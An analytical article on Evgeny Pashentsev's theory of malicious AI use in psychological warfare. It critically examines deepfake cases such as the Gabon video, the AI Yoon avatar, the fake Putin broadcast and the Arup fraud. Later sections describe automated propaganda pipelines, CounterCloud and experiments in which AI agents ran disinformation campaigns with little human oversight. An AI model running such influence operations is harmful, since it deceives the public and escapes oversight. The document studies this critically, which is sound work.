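# Evgeny Pashentsev on deepfakes, bots and AI-driven propaganda in psychological warfare

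## How Pashentsev defines AI as a weapon of psychological warfare

Evgeny Pashentsev is a Russian historian and political analyst who writes about how states, extremists, companies and criminals can use artificial intelligence (AI) to influence people's minds. The tools include deepfakes and bots. Deepfakes are images, videos or voice recordings that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Bots are programs that post, reply or call automatically. Pashentsev is a leading researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry and a professor at St Petersburg State University, on a master's programme in AI and international security. He directs the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, a research association that publishes in Moscow, and coordinates Research MUAI, an international group that began work in 2019.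 MUAI stands for "malicious use of AI", his name for the whole subject.

The fullest statements of Pashentsev's framework are in collective works. He edited *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security*, which the Diplomatic Academy of the MFA of Russia described in *Under the editorship of the Chief Researcher* (2023) as the first comprehensive study of its subject, with 23 contributors from 11 countries. The International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024) covers ten BRICS states, including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Ten researchers wrote it under Pashentsev's coordination, and he alone wrote the introduction and conclusion, which contain most of the theory.

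Pashentsev does this work within the Russian state. It dates back to November 2018, when he gave a speech at a foreign ministry round table, *Artificial Intelligence and Issues of National and International Psychological Security*, on the new opportunities and risks that came with the rapid growth of AI. From 2021 to 2023 he led the Russian side of a project on Northeast Asia funded by the Russian Foundation for Basic Research (a state science fund) and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences. He also expressed his political views in a column about the project's second report, where he wrote that "NATO's aggressive advance to the East" had provoked the war in Ukraine. This background matters because the central word of his theory, "antisocial", requires someone to judge whose purposes harm society, though it doesn't refute his arguments about deepfakes.

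### The basic terms

Much of Pashentsev's vocabulary comes from *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (2019), an article he wrote with Darya Bazarkina, a political scientist who works on terrorism and communication. The article starts from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that people look for safety and stability once they have met their bodily needs. Earlier Russian writers had extended this idea to nations, defining national psychological security as the protection of citizens, groups and the whole population from negative psychological influences. Bazarkina and Pashentsev found no equivalent definition for relations between states, so they defined international psychological security as the protection of international relations from negative information and psychological influences. These influences include deliberate efforts by states,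 non-state groups or supranational bodies to destabilise the international situation, openly or covertly, to gain an advantage over competitors.

Psychological warfare attacks the enemy's public consciousness directly, though often covertly, and aims to achieve a "bloodless total victory" by winning there. This makes it narrower than the many hostile acts that affect morale while pursuing another goal. Economic sanctions, in the article's example, drain an enemy's money and also weaken target groups' willingness to resist.

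Pashentsev (2021) explicitly defined the third term, malicious use of AI, a little later, in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He defined it as an intentional antisocial action, open or hidden. His examples of antisocial circles range from individual criminals, terrorists and neo-fascists to corrupt elements in government, financial and commercial structures, and the media. The word "intentional" excludes accidents and design faults. Whether an intentional action counts as malicious then depends on whether it is antisocial, and for that he gives examples rather than a test.

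The phrase "malicious use" was already in circulation. In February 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues had published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which treated political security as a domain of AI misuse alongside digital and physical security. Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite it for two of their threats: commercial systems that attackers turn to harmful ends, such as drones carrying explosives, and attacks whose initiators are far away in time and space. They add the psychological aftermath, extending the drone example to a series of disasters, perhaps with celebrities among the victims, and the international media frenzy that would follow. The idea that AI threatens politics was not new in 2019, but their attempt to build a whole theory around psychological effects on international relations was more original.

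Pashentsev also uses a stronger term, strategic psychological warfare. He describes it in the abstract of an early 2019 conference paper as targeted, systematic, long-term influence that steers an institution, a country or the entire international system in the direction the leading actor wants. Its promising targets are "unstable dynamic social equilibriums", which he considers especially vulnerable to negative shocks, whether random or deliberate. He doesn't explain in the abstract how to measure instability or how a shock would upset an equilibrium. As it stands, the phrase is an analogy with physical systems, in which a ball resting on a ridge rolls away after a small push and a ball in a bowl rolls back.

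Pashentsev's other writings suggest what might bring a society close to a tipping point. Bazarkina and Pashentsev list conditions that make a terrorist crisis harder to contain: confrontation between major powers, economic crisis, lost confidence in parties and state institutions, and fear of losing work to machines. AI can then speed up the crisis, for instance by synchronising attacks in several countries, until governments have no time for an informed decision and act on emotion. In the 2024 report, Pashentsev describes a loop in which destabilised minds destabilise society, which destabilises minds further. Such a loop would explain how a modest push could have a large effect, but he asserts it without measuring it, and a society can stay angry and distrustful for decades without reaching a tipping point.

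### Three levels of threat

The 2019 article sorts malicious uses of AI by how far they already exist in practice, and by territory, damage, speed and openness. Pashentsev later classifies them in the handbook by the role psychological effects play, and he uses this classification to organise the 2024 report.

- **First level: false images of AI.** Someone deliberately spreads a distorted picture of the technology for the benefit of antisocial groups. Pashentsev's example is the horror story that robots will soon force everyone out of work.
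- **Second level: harmful uses of AI with psychological side effects.** The attacker wants something other than to influence minds. Terrorists might seize the AI system that manages a large city's transport, causing deaths and, with them, panic.
- **Third level: uses of AI meant mainly to act on minds.** A malicious actor might, for example, have a humanoid robot feed people false and disorienting information.

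The first level does not quite fit the heading "malicious use of AI", since Pashentsev notes that AI takes no direct part in it. It could occur with only a newspaper and frightened readers. All three levels involve psychological harm connected in some way to AI, which is a wider subject than misuse of the technology.

A single operation can also move between levels. If terrorists use a drone against civilians, Pashentsev's scheme treats the resulting panic and shock as a side effect, so the attack belongs to the second level. If the attackers add a broad information campaign, perhaps with AI's help, the threat rises to the third. But terrorists usually attack civilians to frighten a much larger public, so psychological damage may be the main purpose even without a campaign. Such an attack would start at the third level under the definition of that level.

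Pashentsev ranks direct action on minds highest, although he accepts that the other levels could be catastrophic and mentions a third world war. His reason is that, at a certain stage of development, methods of acting on minds could let antisocial groups influence or even control public consciousness, and so suddenly destabilise a country. An actor with reliable psychological control over an enemy would need drones and scare stories only in a supporting role. This repeats the 2019 article's idea of a "bloodless total victory", with AI as the means.

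The ranking therefore depends on a power that Pashentsev places in the future. He compares it to Hitler's victory in the Reichstag election of 1933, which he attributes to manipulation of the public consciousness. The example is weak support because Hitler's government held that election under an emergency decree, with many Communists in custody and stormtroopers on the streets, and the Nazis still took only about 44 per cent of the vote. Propaganda mattered, but it was used alongside force, so the election is closer to the drone attack with its information campaign than to control of minds.

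### What AI adds to psychological operations

In *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Pashentsev lists nine advantages that AI may give to offensive or defensive psychological operations. He says operators can use AI to generate more information to destabilise an adversary, and to produce and spread it faster. AI also offers new ways to obtain and process data, forecast events, base decisions on very large datasets and educate people with intelligent systems. It can make the output more believable and strengthen its effect on an audience's intellect and feelings. The ninth advantage is a higher level of thinking in the future, through AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and through closer merging of people with machines.

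An earlier version of the list, from 2021, had eight entries. Pashentsev's judgements changed quickly between the two.

| Advantage | Judgement in 2021 | Judgement in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of information | Achieved | Achieved |
| Speed of production and spread | Achieved | Achieved |
| Obtaining and processing data | In development | Achieved |
| Predictive analytics | In development | Achieved |
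| Support for decisions | In development | Achieved |
| Educating people with intelligent systems | Not on the list | Achieved |
| Credibility | In development | Not yet in practical use |
| Intellectual and emotional impact | In development | Not yet in practical use |
| Methods of persuasion | In development | No longer a separate entry |
| Higher level of thinking | Not on the list | May need scientific breakthroughs |

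Pashentsev called the 2021 assessment qualitative and rather approximate. He drew the later one from the Northeast Asia project, and says the six achieved advantages exceed unaided human capabilities in several important respects, but not all. He sets no threshold for "achieved", so readers cannot tell how much of the change within a year came from better technology and how much from more generous judgement.

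The six achieved advantages in the table let an operator write more, write faster and know more about the target. Credibility and emotional impact are effects on the audience, and in 2022 Pashentsev did not count them as achieved. He repeated that judgement in 2024, but expected improvements in existing technology to close the gap in the foreseeable future. By his account, AI had made psychological operations faster and better informed but not yet more convincing, although the top rank of the third level depends on convincing people.

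Pashentsev argues that the gap might close suddenly. He cites an experiment, described in both the column and the 2024 report, in which researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took an AI system for designing medicines and reversed its goal, so that it searched for poisons. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new ones that it predicted to be more toxic. He thinks it reasonable to suspect that the same reversal could find the best ways to harm public consciousness. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the drug designers already had a numerical prediction of toxicity to reverse. Advertisers can similarly count clicks or sales, but there is no agreed score for damage to a society's consciousness, so developers could not specify what the system should maximize.

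Anyone can use these advantages, including those who regard themselves as defenders. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Psychological Security*, a paper Pashentsev co-wrote, Averkin, Bazarkina and colleagues (2019) proposed using decision-support systems in psychological warfare. These systems would combine neural networks with fuzzy cognitive maps, diagrams of causes and effects that give each link a strength. The same forecast of unrest could help a government calm a city or help an attacker decide when to act.

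### Tools in combination, and the "sick society"

Pashentsev objects to studying deepfakes, bots and predictive analytics separately, because doing so misses how they reinforce each other. A perception management campaign, a planned effort to shape how a target audience sees events, can use all of them. Bots can push a topic until people think it important, which media researchers call agenda setting. Software that detects emotion in text can find the people whom the topic upsets, and a deepfake can then seem to confirm what they already suspect. Bazarkina and Pashentsev took this reasoning furthest in 2019, when they imagined "synthetic information products" with interchangeable modules, like those in some malicious software. One module would make large numbers of people depressed, and another would then prompt them to perform set actions. They borrowed the concept from the Russian writers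 Larina and Ovchinskiy and gave no working example.

This is sound advice to investigators, since propagandists do not limit themselves to one tool. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because if an experiment finds that a deepfake alone barely moves opinion, a defender can reply that the effect comes from the combination of tools. To be useful, the claim needs a comparison between the tools used together and the same tools used separately. Pashentsev states it as a principle without making that comparison.

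In the 2022 column, Pashentsev wrote that the threats are much higher in a "sick society" than in a healthy one, especially when society regresses while technology advances. The symptoms he gives are inflation and debt, a thousand billionaires growing richer during a crisis, and political, racial and national conflict that widening inequality makes worse. In his view, AI can serve either a more socially oriented order or a high-tech dictatorship, so the main cause of danger is the society that uses it. He concludes that tools for detecting deepfakes will not help if they come from governments and corporations that people do not trust. This is persuasive as far as it goes, because a warning label works only on people who trust its source.

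Pashentsev also makes a broader claim, that people who say they distrust AI really distrust the institutions behind it, but his evidence for this is weaker. In the International Center's 2024 report he cites Gallup figures from 2023, when 8 per cent of Americans had confidence in Congress and 26 per cent in the presidency, alongside a survey by KPMG Australia and the University of Queensland of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Between 56 and 75 per cent of respondents in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI systems, and trust was lowest in Finland, at 16 per cent. But Finns regularly report some of the highest trust in public institutions in Europe. If distrust of AI were mainly distrust of the authorities, Finns should be among those who trust AI most. The survey's own explanation for the higher figures was the faster adoption of AI in those four countries and its growing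 economic importance there.

### Who decides what is malicious

The word "antisocial" is the hardest part of Pashentsev's framework to apply to a real conflict. He says Western technology companies played an "extremely dangerous role" after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, citing as one example Microsoft's help in moving the Ukrainian government's digital infrastructure to data centres across Europe. A Ukrainian official would describe the same act as protecting a society from attack. The definition of malicious use could not settle their disagreement, although they would agree on every fact about the servers, because it depends on a prior judgement about the war.

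The definition exempts no country. It names corrupt state institutions, and Pashentsev writes that agenda setting is being turned into a weapon outside the United States as well. Bazarkina and Pashentsev call it "completely unacceptable" to improve perception management for corrupt elites, whether they rule as an open dictatorship or behind a democratic façade. The 2024 report includes a chapter on Russia that the two wrote together, though its stated subject is threats to Russia's psychological security. A critic of the Russian government could apply the same definitions to Moscow, which confirms that the political judgement comes from the person who uses them.

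Pashentsev's first level of threat to psychological security covers false pictures of AI, but only when the distortion is deliberate and benefits antisocial groups. It includes hype as well as fear, because people who inflate expectations of AI can mislead investors and officials and set up a market collapse. Honest warnings fall outside it, even mistaken ones. Without that limit, a government could treat sincere warnings as hostile influence, including Pashentsev's own. He expects unemployment to worsen sharply as AI develops and thinks that human-level AI could easily become a weapon of mass destruction.

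That answer works only if an analyst can tell deliberate distortion from honest error, and Pashentsev is quick to infer motive from interest. He writes that it was "hardly by chance" that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke more moderately about the dangers of advanced AI after Microsoft strengthened its position in the company. He may be right about Altman, but almost everyone who speaks publicly about AI has an employer, funder or government with a stake in what they say, and by that standard of proof any of them could count as a first-level threat.

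## Deepfakes and political avatars

In their 2019 article, Bazarkina and Pashentsev gave deepfakes a single paragraph in a longer list of threats. Their main example was a hypothetical fake video of Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, or another official discussing plans to take over the Temple Mount and Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, a site sacred to both Jews and Muslims. They thought such a video "could spread like wildfire". Such a fake could set off financial panic, a trade war or a shooting war. They considered it just as dangerous that people might stop trusting genuine video and audio. Pashentsev later added two more kinds of harm: a synthetic double can make a politician look better than the real person, and a cloned face or voice can trick a company into paying a criminal.

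The article also relayed experts' warning that deepfakes might be realistic enough to manipulate elections and global politics "as early as 2020". Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, concluded that malicious political deepfakes did not affect the vote. He attributes this to the warnings, which prompted social networks and others to take a more active role. That may be right, but deepfakes would also have had no effect if the experts had overrated the threat. In *Malicious use of deepfakes and political stability* (2020), Pashentsev still argued that cheap, varied and ever better deepfakes were a growing danger to democracy. He nonetheless opposed a complete ban, because the technology has good uses in education and health care and can even supply decoys that draw criminals away from their intended victims.

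### The president of Gabon

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke on 24 October 2018 and spent the following months in hospitals abroad. His government revealed so little that some people thought he was dead. He then recorded a New Year's address in Morocco. Mail & Guardian's *Bongo speaks for first time after stroke* (2019) dates the release to Monday 31 December, a day before the date Pashentsev gives. On 7 January soldiers announced a "national restoration council" on state radio, but their coup failed within hours.

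In the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's 2024 report, Pashentsev writes that people mistook the video of President Bongo for a deepfake, and that this "became the reason" for the coup attempt. The first claim is sound. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) quotes Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against Bongo, calling it a deepfake because the president's eyes moved out of step with his jaw. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the normal rate. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, thought something looked wrong, while the detection firm Deeptrace Labs thought the video was probably real, but neither gave a definite verdict. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reports that later forensic analysis found no manipulation.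 Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist who also suspected a cover-up, had offered the simpler explanation from the start that the man in the video was Bongo and that he had had a stroke.

The second claim goes further than the evidence. The coup's leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). This complaint about a sick president makes most sense if the video was genuine, and DW's article does not mention deepfakes. The soldiers also accused the Bongo family, in power for half a century, of misrule, according to Democracy Chronicles' *Gabon coup attempt*. Internet Without Borders, a digital rights group, calls the video one of the triggers in *Gabon*, which seems fair. Rumours of a deepfake were circulating and the soldiers cited the video, but nobody has shown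 that the rumours prompted them to act.

Gabon is still Pashentsev's best example of the danger of doubt, because the recording did political damage although it was genuine. Aviv Ovadya, a misinformation researcher, told Mother Jones that a suspect video creates uncertainty "whether or not it is real", and that the resulting argument harms newsrooms and whole societies. Pashentsev adds that small, poor countries are more exposed because the big platforms moderate less there. In 2019 Facebook removed 7,960 items in Pakistan after requests from governments, courts and others, but only six in Morocco, the highest figure in Africa. More moderation would hardly have helped Bongo, though, because removing a genuine address by the president would have reinforced public suspicions.

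### The "AI Yoon" avatar

In South Korea, Yoon Suk-yeol's own campaign created an avatar of him when he ran as a conservative candidate in the March 2022 presidential election. Yoon read about 3,000 sentences over 20 hours so that developers could build it. In an article for the Korea Economic Institute, Dongwoo Kim describes how the campaign used the avatar. Voters sent in questions, young staff managed the replies, and the party leader screened them before the avatar spoke. Asked whether it would save President Moon Jae-in or Yoon's rival Lee Jae-myung from drowning, it replied that it would cheer for both "from far, far away". Closer to the election, the campaign texted supporters clips with messages for their region.

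The avatar introduced itself as "AI Yoon Suk-yeol" in its first clip, and from 11 January 2022 the Election Commission required every such clip to carry a label. So AI Yoon was a deepfake in the technical sense, but without the deception that most people associate with the word.

Pashentsev worries more about flattery than deception. He argues that an avatar can reinforce "inflated qualities" in the public mind and that, since it never needs rest, the real person will find it harder and harder to compete. He asks whether "deepfake presidents" will replace televised ones. Kim gives a detail that supports his concern about flattery. The real Yoon was known for shaking his head from side to side, which earned him a mocking nickname, but the avatar kept its head still. An official of the rival Democratic Party complained that the avatar "purposefully hid Mr. Yoon's flaws", according to a news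 report kept in the AI Incident Database. A label does not solve this, because a viewer can know that a clip is synthetic and still come away thinking that Yoon is quick and funny. But speechwriters and portrait photographers have long flattered candidates too, and Pashentsev does not explain at what point flattery becomes malicious.

Pashentsev also states as fact, in his 2022 column and the 2024 report, that the avatar "helped him win the election". *AI for President*, a short news item about the campaign, repeats the claim. None of the three gives evidence that the avatar gained votes. Pashentsev mentions seven million visitors to the website where people could question the avatar, but an AFP story published by the George Herald as *Deepfake democracy* (2022) put the number who asked it anything in the tens of thousands. We can infer little about votes from either figure.

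Yoon won by only 0.73 percentage points (*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, 2026), so even a small effect from his avatar could have been decisive, as could any other small effect in the race. Lee also had an avatar, which presented 226 local promises around the country, so the result depended on the difference between the two avatars' effects rather than the whole effect of Yoon's. Research on the election, such as *Political Alternation and Electoral Dynamics in South Korea*, attributes Yoon's victory to young voters, anti-feminist feeling, the pandemic, and anger about housing and unequal work. No known study isolates the avatar's contribution. Such a study might have been possible if the campaign had texted the clips to a random selection of districts.

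A later case was more technically advanced, but its effect is just as hard to judge. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) reports that Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, used an avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters, and that he finished fifth of 56 candidates. This was a good result for an unknown outsider, but a clever candidate with a novel campaign might have achieved it without an avatar.

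### Trump's arrest and the Pentagon explosion

Two fakes from 2023 come closer to the 2019 article's idea of a sudden shock. In March, Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, used an image generator to make pictures of Donald Trump falling down during an arrest. He posted them on Twitter with a caption saying he was making pictures while waiting for the real arrest. Within two days the posts had nearly 5 million views. The 2024 report presents the pictures as a case study of how deepfakes create confusion during fast-moving news.

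The pictures drew nearly 5 million views, but that figure doesn't show how many people were fooled. Higgins had told readers that he made the pictures, the officers' badges were blurry, and Pashentsev quotes a journalist who called them "very obviously fake". The same journalist said that nobody could look at them without a strong emotional reaction, which may matter more. It's also hard to see Higgins as an antisocial actor, since the risk came from people who passed the pictures on without his caption.

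The Pentagon image briefly deceived people. In May 2023, several Twitter accounts with blue check marks, one of them posing as part of Bloomberg News, shared what looked like an AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the building. Local officials said there had been no explosion. Pashentsev mentions only a "brief dip" in the stock market. According to news reports at the time, the Dow Jones index fell by about 80 points, roughly a quarter of one per cent, and recovered in under ten minutes.

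This is evidence that fakes can do harm by causing financial panic, since a single crude picture moved prices in the world's largest stock market. It also shows how quickly such a panic can end. The picture showed a named place in a city full of reporters, so anyone nearby could check it, and traders had a financial reason to find out whether it was real. The Netanyahu fake would be much harder to disprove because it concerns a secret intention, and people would expect an official denial even if the plan were real.

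### Deepfake fraud

Pashentsev places deepfake fraud on the border between the second level of threat, where harm to minds is a side effect, and the third, where it is the purpose. A fraudster who clones a manager's voice manipulates one person for a few minutes to get money. When a deepfake shapes the reactions of a mass audience, Pashentsev moves it to the third level. This rule combines the size of the audience with the attacker's aim, so a case can fit the third level by one criterion and the second by the other. In September 2021, fraudsters ran a Facebook advertisement with a deepfake of Oleg Tinkov, the founder of Tinkoff Bank, who appeared to promise bonuses to investors. People who clicked reached a page that asked for their name, email address and phone number. The advertisement targeted the general public, but its aim was theft, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev put the case at the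 second level in their chapter on Russia in the 2024 report.

In their other examples, the method becomes more personal. In early 2024 Russian media warned of fake voice messages on social networks. The AI developer Roman Dushkin said that some models could produce any text in a person's voice from only 3 to 20 seconds of speech, and that even close relatives would struggle to tell the difference. Staff at his own university, MEPhI in Moscow, were already receiving written messages from people posing as the rector. He expected fake voice messages next, since recordings of the rector were public.

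In 2022 Pashentsev called the use of deepfakes to trick companies "fairly minor—for now", because it was still uncommon. The 2024 report relies on figures from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, to show growth since then. Sumsub detected ten times as many deepfakes in 2023 as in 2022, with increases of 1,740 per cent in North America and 410 per cent in Latin America, and 88 per cent of the cases involved cryptocurrency businesses. Sumsub counted what its own systems caught, so its figures rise when it gains customers or improves its software as well as when fraud grows. Percentages this large also usually start from a small base.

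There are few published statistics on deepfake fraud as a separate crime, and the best police evidence is a single case. In February 2024 Hong Kong police said that an office worker had sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call in which every other participant was fake. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The description "fairly minor" seems out of date after a loss of that size, even if such calls remain rare.

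ANO Dialog Regions (2026), a state-backed organisation that monitors false content online, identified 24 deepfakes in Russia in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025, including 288 in the last quarter of 2025. The rise is steep, though its staff may also have become better at finding deepfakes. The counts do not separate fraud from politics. The organisation also reports about 8 million fakes of every kind in 2025, but that total presumably includes copies, so it is not directly comparable with the deepfake count.

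### Deepfakes of the Russian president

Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe two fake Vladimir Putins in the same chapter and treat both as part of psychological warfare. The first appeared in 2020, when the American group RepresentUs made advertisements with deepfakes of Putin and the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. The fake leaders told Americans that nobody needed to interfere in US elections because the country would destroy its own democracy. The group wanted viewers to check their voter registration and volunteer at the polls, and each video ended with a notice that the footage was not real. Fox News, CNN and MSNBC were due to show the advertisements but dropped them at the last minute.

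The chapter classes the videos as a third-level threat because they reinforce a stereotype of Russia's leader as a dictator. This stretches the category a long way. The videos were satire and carried a label, and if an unflattering stereotype is enough, most political cartoons drawn with AI would also qualify. Svetlana Shomova, a political scientist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, suggests a more workable approach in *«Ах, обмануть меня не трудно…»* ("Ah, it is not hard to deceive me…", 2025), which treats a deepfake as a technology first and an attempt to deceive only second. An analyst can then call the RepresentUs videos deepfakes without calling them disinformation.

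The second fake Putin was much more serious. On 5 June 2023, radio and television stations in several Russian regions broadcast an address in which he seemed to declare martial law in three regions and announce a mobilisation. Bazarkina and Pashentsev say it opened "a new stage of psychological confrontation" in the war over Ukraine. They don't report how many people believed it or what anyone did as a result. Part of its force must have come from being broadcast where people would expect to hear a real announcement. A skilled impersonator might have managed something similar on the radio.

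### Detection and trust

In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev thought that a reliable way to detect deepfakes could be years away. Shomova finds that complete detection is still some way off, because forgers improve along with the tools. Köbis and colleagues reported in 2021 that people could not detect deepfakes but thought they could. Popular lists of warning signs can even do harm. A Russian media encyclopedia that Shomova cites tells readers to look for people who blink too rarely, but Bongo's critics noticed this sign in him when he was recovering from a stroke. Shomova also describes people deliberately discrediting genuine material by calling it a deepfake.

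Pashentsev's "sick society" objection is that detection tools will not help if they come from institutions people distrust. The objection would apply even to perfect software. In the 2024 report he blames American politics in particular, where legislators have set about banning deepfakes while the law still lets candidates lie. He suggests that voters would be less ready to believe a deepfake if candidates lied less.

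The cases partly support his view. In Gabon, the government that vouched for the video had also hidden the president's illness, so people had little reason to believe it. In the Pentagon case, people accepted a denial from local officials within minutes, although Americans' confidence in their national institutions was very low at the time. The outcome seems to depend on whether people trust the particular source on the particular question, and whether they can check for themselves. Distrust of "the authorities" is too general a measure to predict either outcome.

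Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in *Communication Research* in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. These findings make deepfakes look more dangerous than they did in Pashentsev's 2022 scorecard, where he counted neither credibility nor emotional impact among the advantages AI had already achieved. A deepfake may have some emotional impact without being credible, as the reaction to Higgins's pictures also suggested. But the findings weaken Pashentsev's explanation about trust, because the video affected these viewers even though they already doubted it, and a more trusted government could not have told them much that they didn't suspect.

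Researchers disagree about how large the danger is. Rakipi, Caltagirone and Dimitrova argue in *Democracy Distorted* that deepfakes now spread faster than anyone can verify them and threaten the shared evidence that public debate depends on. *Deepfakes Primer and Forecast*, an older paper from the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, concluded that the risks were real but narrower than people often claimed, and that deepfakes might distract from deeper problems with online disinformation. Pashentsev holds a similar view on that last point, though he and the centre agree on little else.

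In *Dipfakes as a social threat*, Davydov, Matveeva and Saponova (2025) surveyed 33 Russian experts, who rated individual habits of "digital hygiene" the most effective protection. This is good advice against fraud. An employee who hangs up and calls the rector back on a known number will foil a cloned-voice scam without needing to detect the fake. A voter can't check a video of a politician this way, and extra care may not be enough. Research on health misinformation described in Sungkyunkwan University's *The vivid realism of AI deepfakes undermines our judgement* found that false beliefs increased more after exposure to deepfakes among people who cared more about accuracy.

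## Bots and automated campaigns by states, extremists and criminals

A deepfake has no effect until people see it, and bots are one way to spread it. In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev listed the parts of an automated campaign, then combined them in hypothetical terrorist attacks. In such a campaign, software first measures an audience's mood, and a forecasting system predicts when that mood will turn into unrest. A person or a language model then writes messages to suit the moment, and bots repeat them until the issue seems important.

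### How an automated campaign would work

Sentiment analysis software gauges moods by searching blogs, forums, articles and polls for emotionally loaded words that reveal what a writer thinks of a topic. The simplest programs count words from a list, while newer ones use a neural network trained on texts that people have labelled positive, negative or neutral. Across millions of posts, this gives an operator an idea of who is angry and about what. The result is rough because the programs misread irony, and because a gloomy text about a war isn't necessarily hostile to either side.

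For the forecasting step, the two authors use the term "prognostic weapons", meaning predictive methods, based on AI and very large datasets, that let someone alter the future in their own interests and against the target's. Their example is EMBERS, which began in 2012 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. EMBERS processed about five million messages a day, from Twitter posts to economic indicators, and produced more than 50 forecasts of civil unrest for 30 days ahead. Each forecast gave a date, a place, the type of event and the group that would protest. It covered ten Latin American countries, and an outside team checked its forecasts against what happened. Its successes included forecasting the mass protests in Brazil in June 2013.

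That record makes EMBERS useful for forecasting protests, but an attacker trying to provoke one would also need to know what causes them. A system can detect that rising prices and angry hashtags tend to come before a protest without showing whether ten thousand extra hashtags would cause one. Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't explain how an attacker would work out causes from such correlations. A forecast could still help an attacker choose when to act, which is its role in their scenarios.

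Language models have since made the messages easy to write. In his article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Pashentsev describes VotivateAI, a company close to the US Democratic Party. Its AI "volunteer" can phone thousands of voters without a break, and another product makes personalized videos to move people to action. He finds it easy to imagine malicious actors using such tailored appeals in a crisis.

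Bots then set the agenda by repeating the messages. Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite an estimate that bots made up over half of all online traffic in 2016. But that figure includes the programs search engines use to index websites, so it doesn't measure how much of what people read comes from bots. Agenda setting depends on exposure, so a thousand accounts that only follow each other can post all day without changing what anyone thinks is important.

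### CounterCloud

Pashentsev's main example of full automation is CounterCloud, which someone using the name Nea Paw presented in 2023. Hackfest's *Hacking Reality* (2023), the programme note for a conference talk, describes it as a two-month experiment. The system watched a fixed list of sources, including the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. When it found a narrative Paw wanted to counter, a language model wrote an opposing article, which the system credited to an invented journalist and posted on a website with fake reader comments. It could also answer social media posts, and WIRED saw its replies to the Russian embassy and to Chinese outlets that had criticised the United States.

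IT World Canada's *Researcher build AI propaganda machine to highlight the evils of disinformation* puts the machine's cost at under $400 a month, as Pashentsev does. PGI, a security company, gives the same price but adds that the project needed two engineers. The $400 presumably excludes their time, which would have cost far more.

Pashentsev also repeats the claim that the system produced "convincing" content 90 per cent of the time, without saying that this was the developers' judgement. PGI objects that the developers never explained how they measured it. PGI also reports that the system struggled to work hate speech and conspiracy theories smoothly into news-style articles, although it managed this in short posts.

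Pashentsev correctly describes CounterCloud's output as anti-Russian. He says it cast doubt on "the original article", but leaves out that the originals included articles from Russian state media. Without that detail, a system built to answer propaganda looks like an unprovoked attack on Russia. CounterCloud was still producing disinformation, though, because its answers included invented stories and historical events.

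Paw kept the website closed and gave samples to WIRED rather than the public. CounterCloud is therefore good evidence that propaganda is cheap to produce, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have read or believed it, and finding an audience is usually harder than producing the material.

Later experiments have automated more of the work. Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* describes AI agents that developed narratives, published and amplified them, observed who encountered them and used the results in later decisions. PGI's description of CounterCloud mentions no such feedback, so this looks like an advance, although the experiment ran on a simulated social platform. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* likewise concludes that groups of AI agents can run full disinformation campaigns with minimal human oversight, and it reports exploitable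 weaknesses in all eight language models tested.

### The case against American technology companies

Among states, Pashentsev applies the idea of agenda setting mainly to the United States. In the 2024 report by the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, he argues that American technology companies dropped their claim to neutrality after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He concludes that agenda setting in the United States now openly serves military and political interests and psychological warfare. Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and many others suspended business in Russia. In June 2022 General Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency, told Sky News that the United States had conducted offensive, defensive and information operations in support of Ukraine. Pashentsev says such operations would be impossible without the technology companies.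 He suggests that the companies take part because their usefulness in war protects them from regulation and criticism, and because military work can make up for the lost Russian market.

Nakasone's statement is strong evidence that the United States ran information operations. But in the quoted passage he doesn't mention the companies or what people saw on their platforms, so Pashentsev is inferring that part of the argument. Leaving a market or hosting a government's files isn't agenda setting, because neither changes how often people come across a subject.

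Bazarkina and Pashentsev have better evidence in their chapter on Russia. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company, said that Google would rank RT and Sputnik lower in its results. He said he opposed censorship but strongly favoured ranking. Search ranking affects what millions of people see first, so this was agenda setting in the strict sense, by a company with far more reach than any known bot network. However, Google did it openly, and readers could still find both outlets. Whether it was psychological warfare or an ordinary judgement about quality depends largely on whether RT is a news organisation or an arm of the Russian state.

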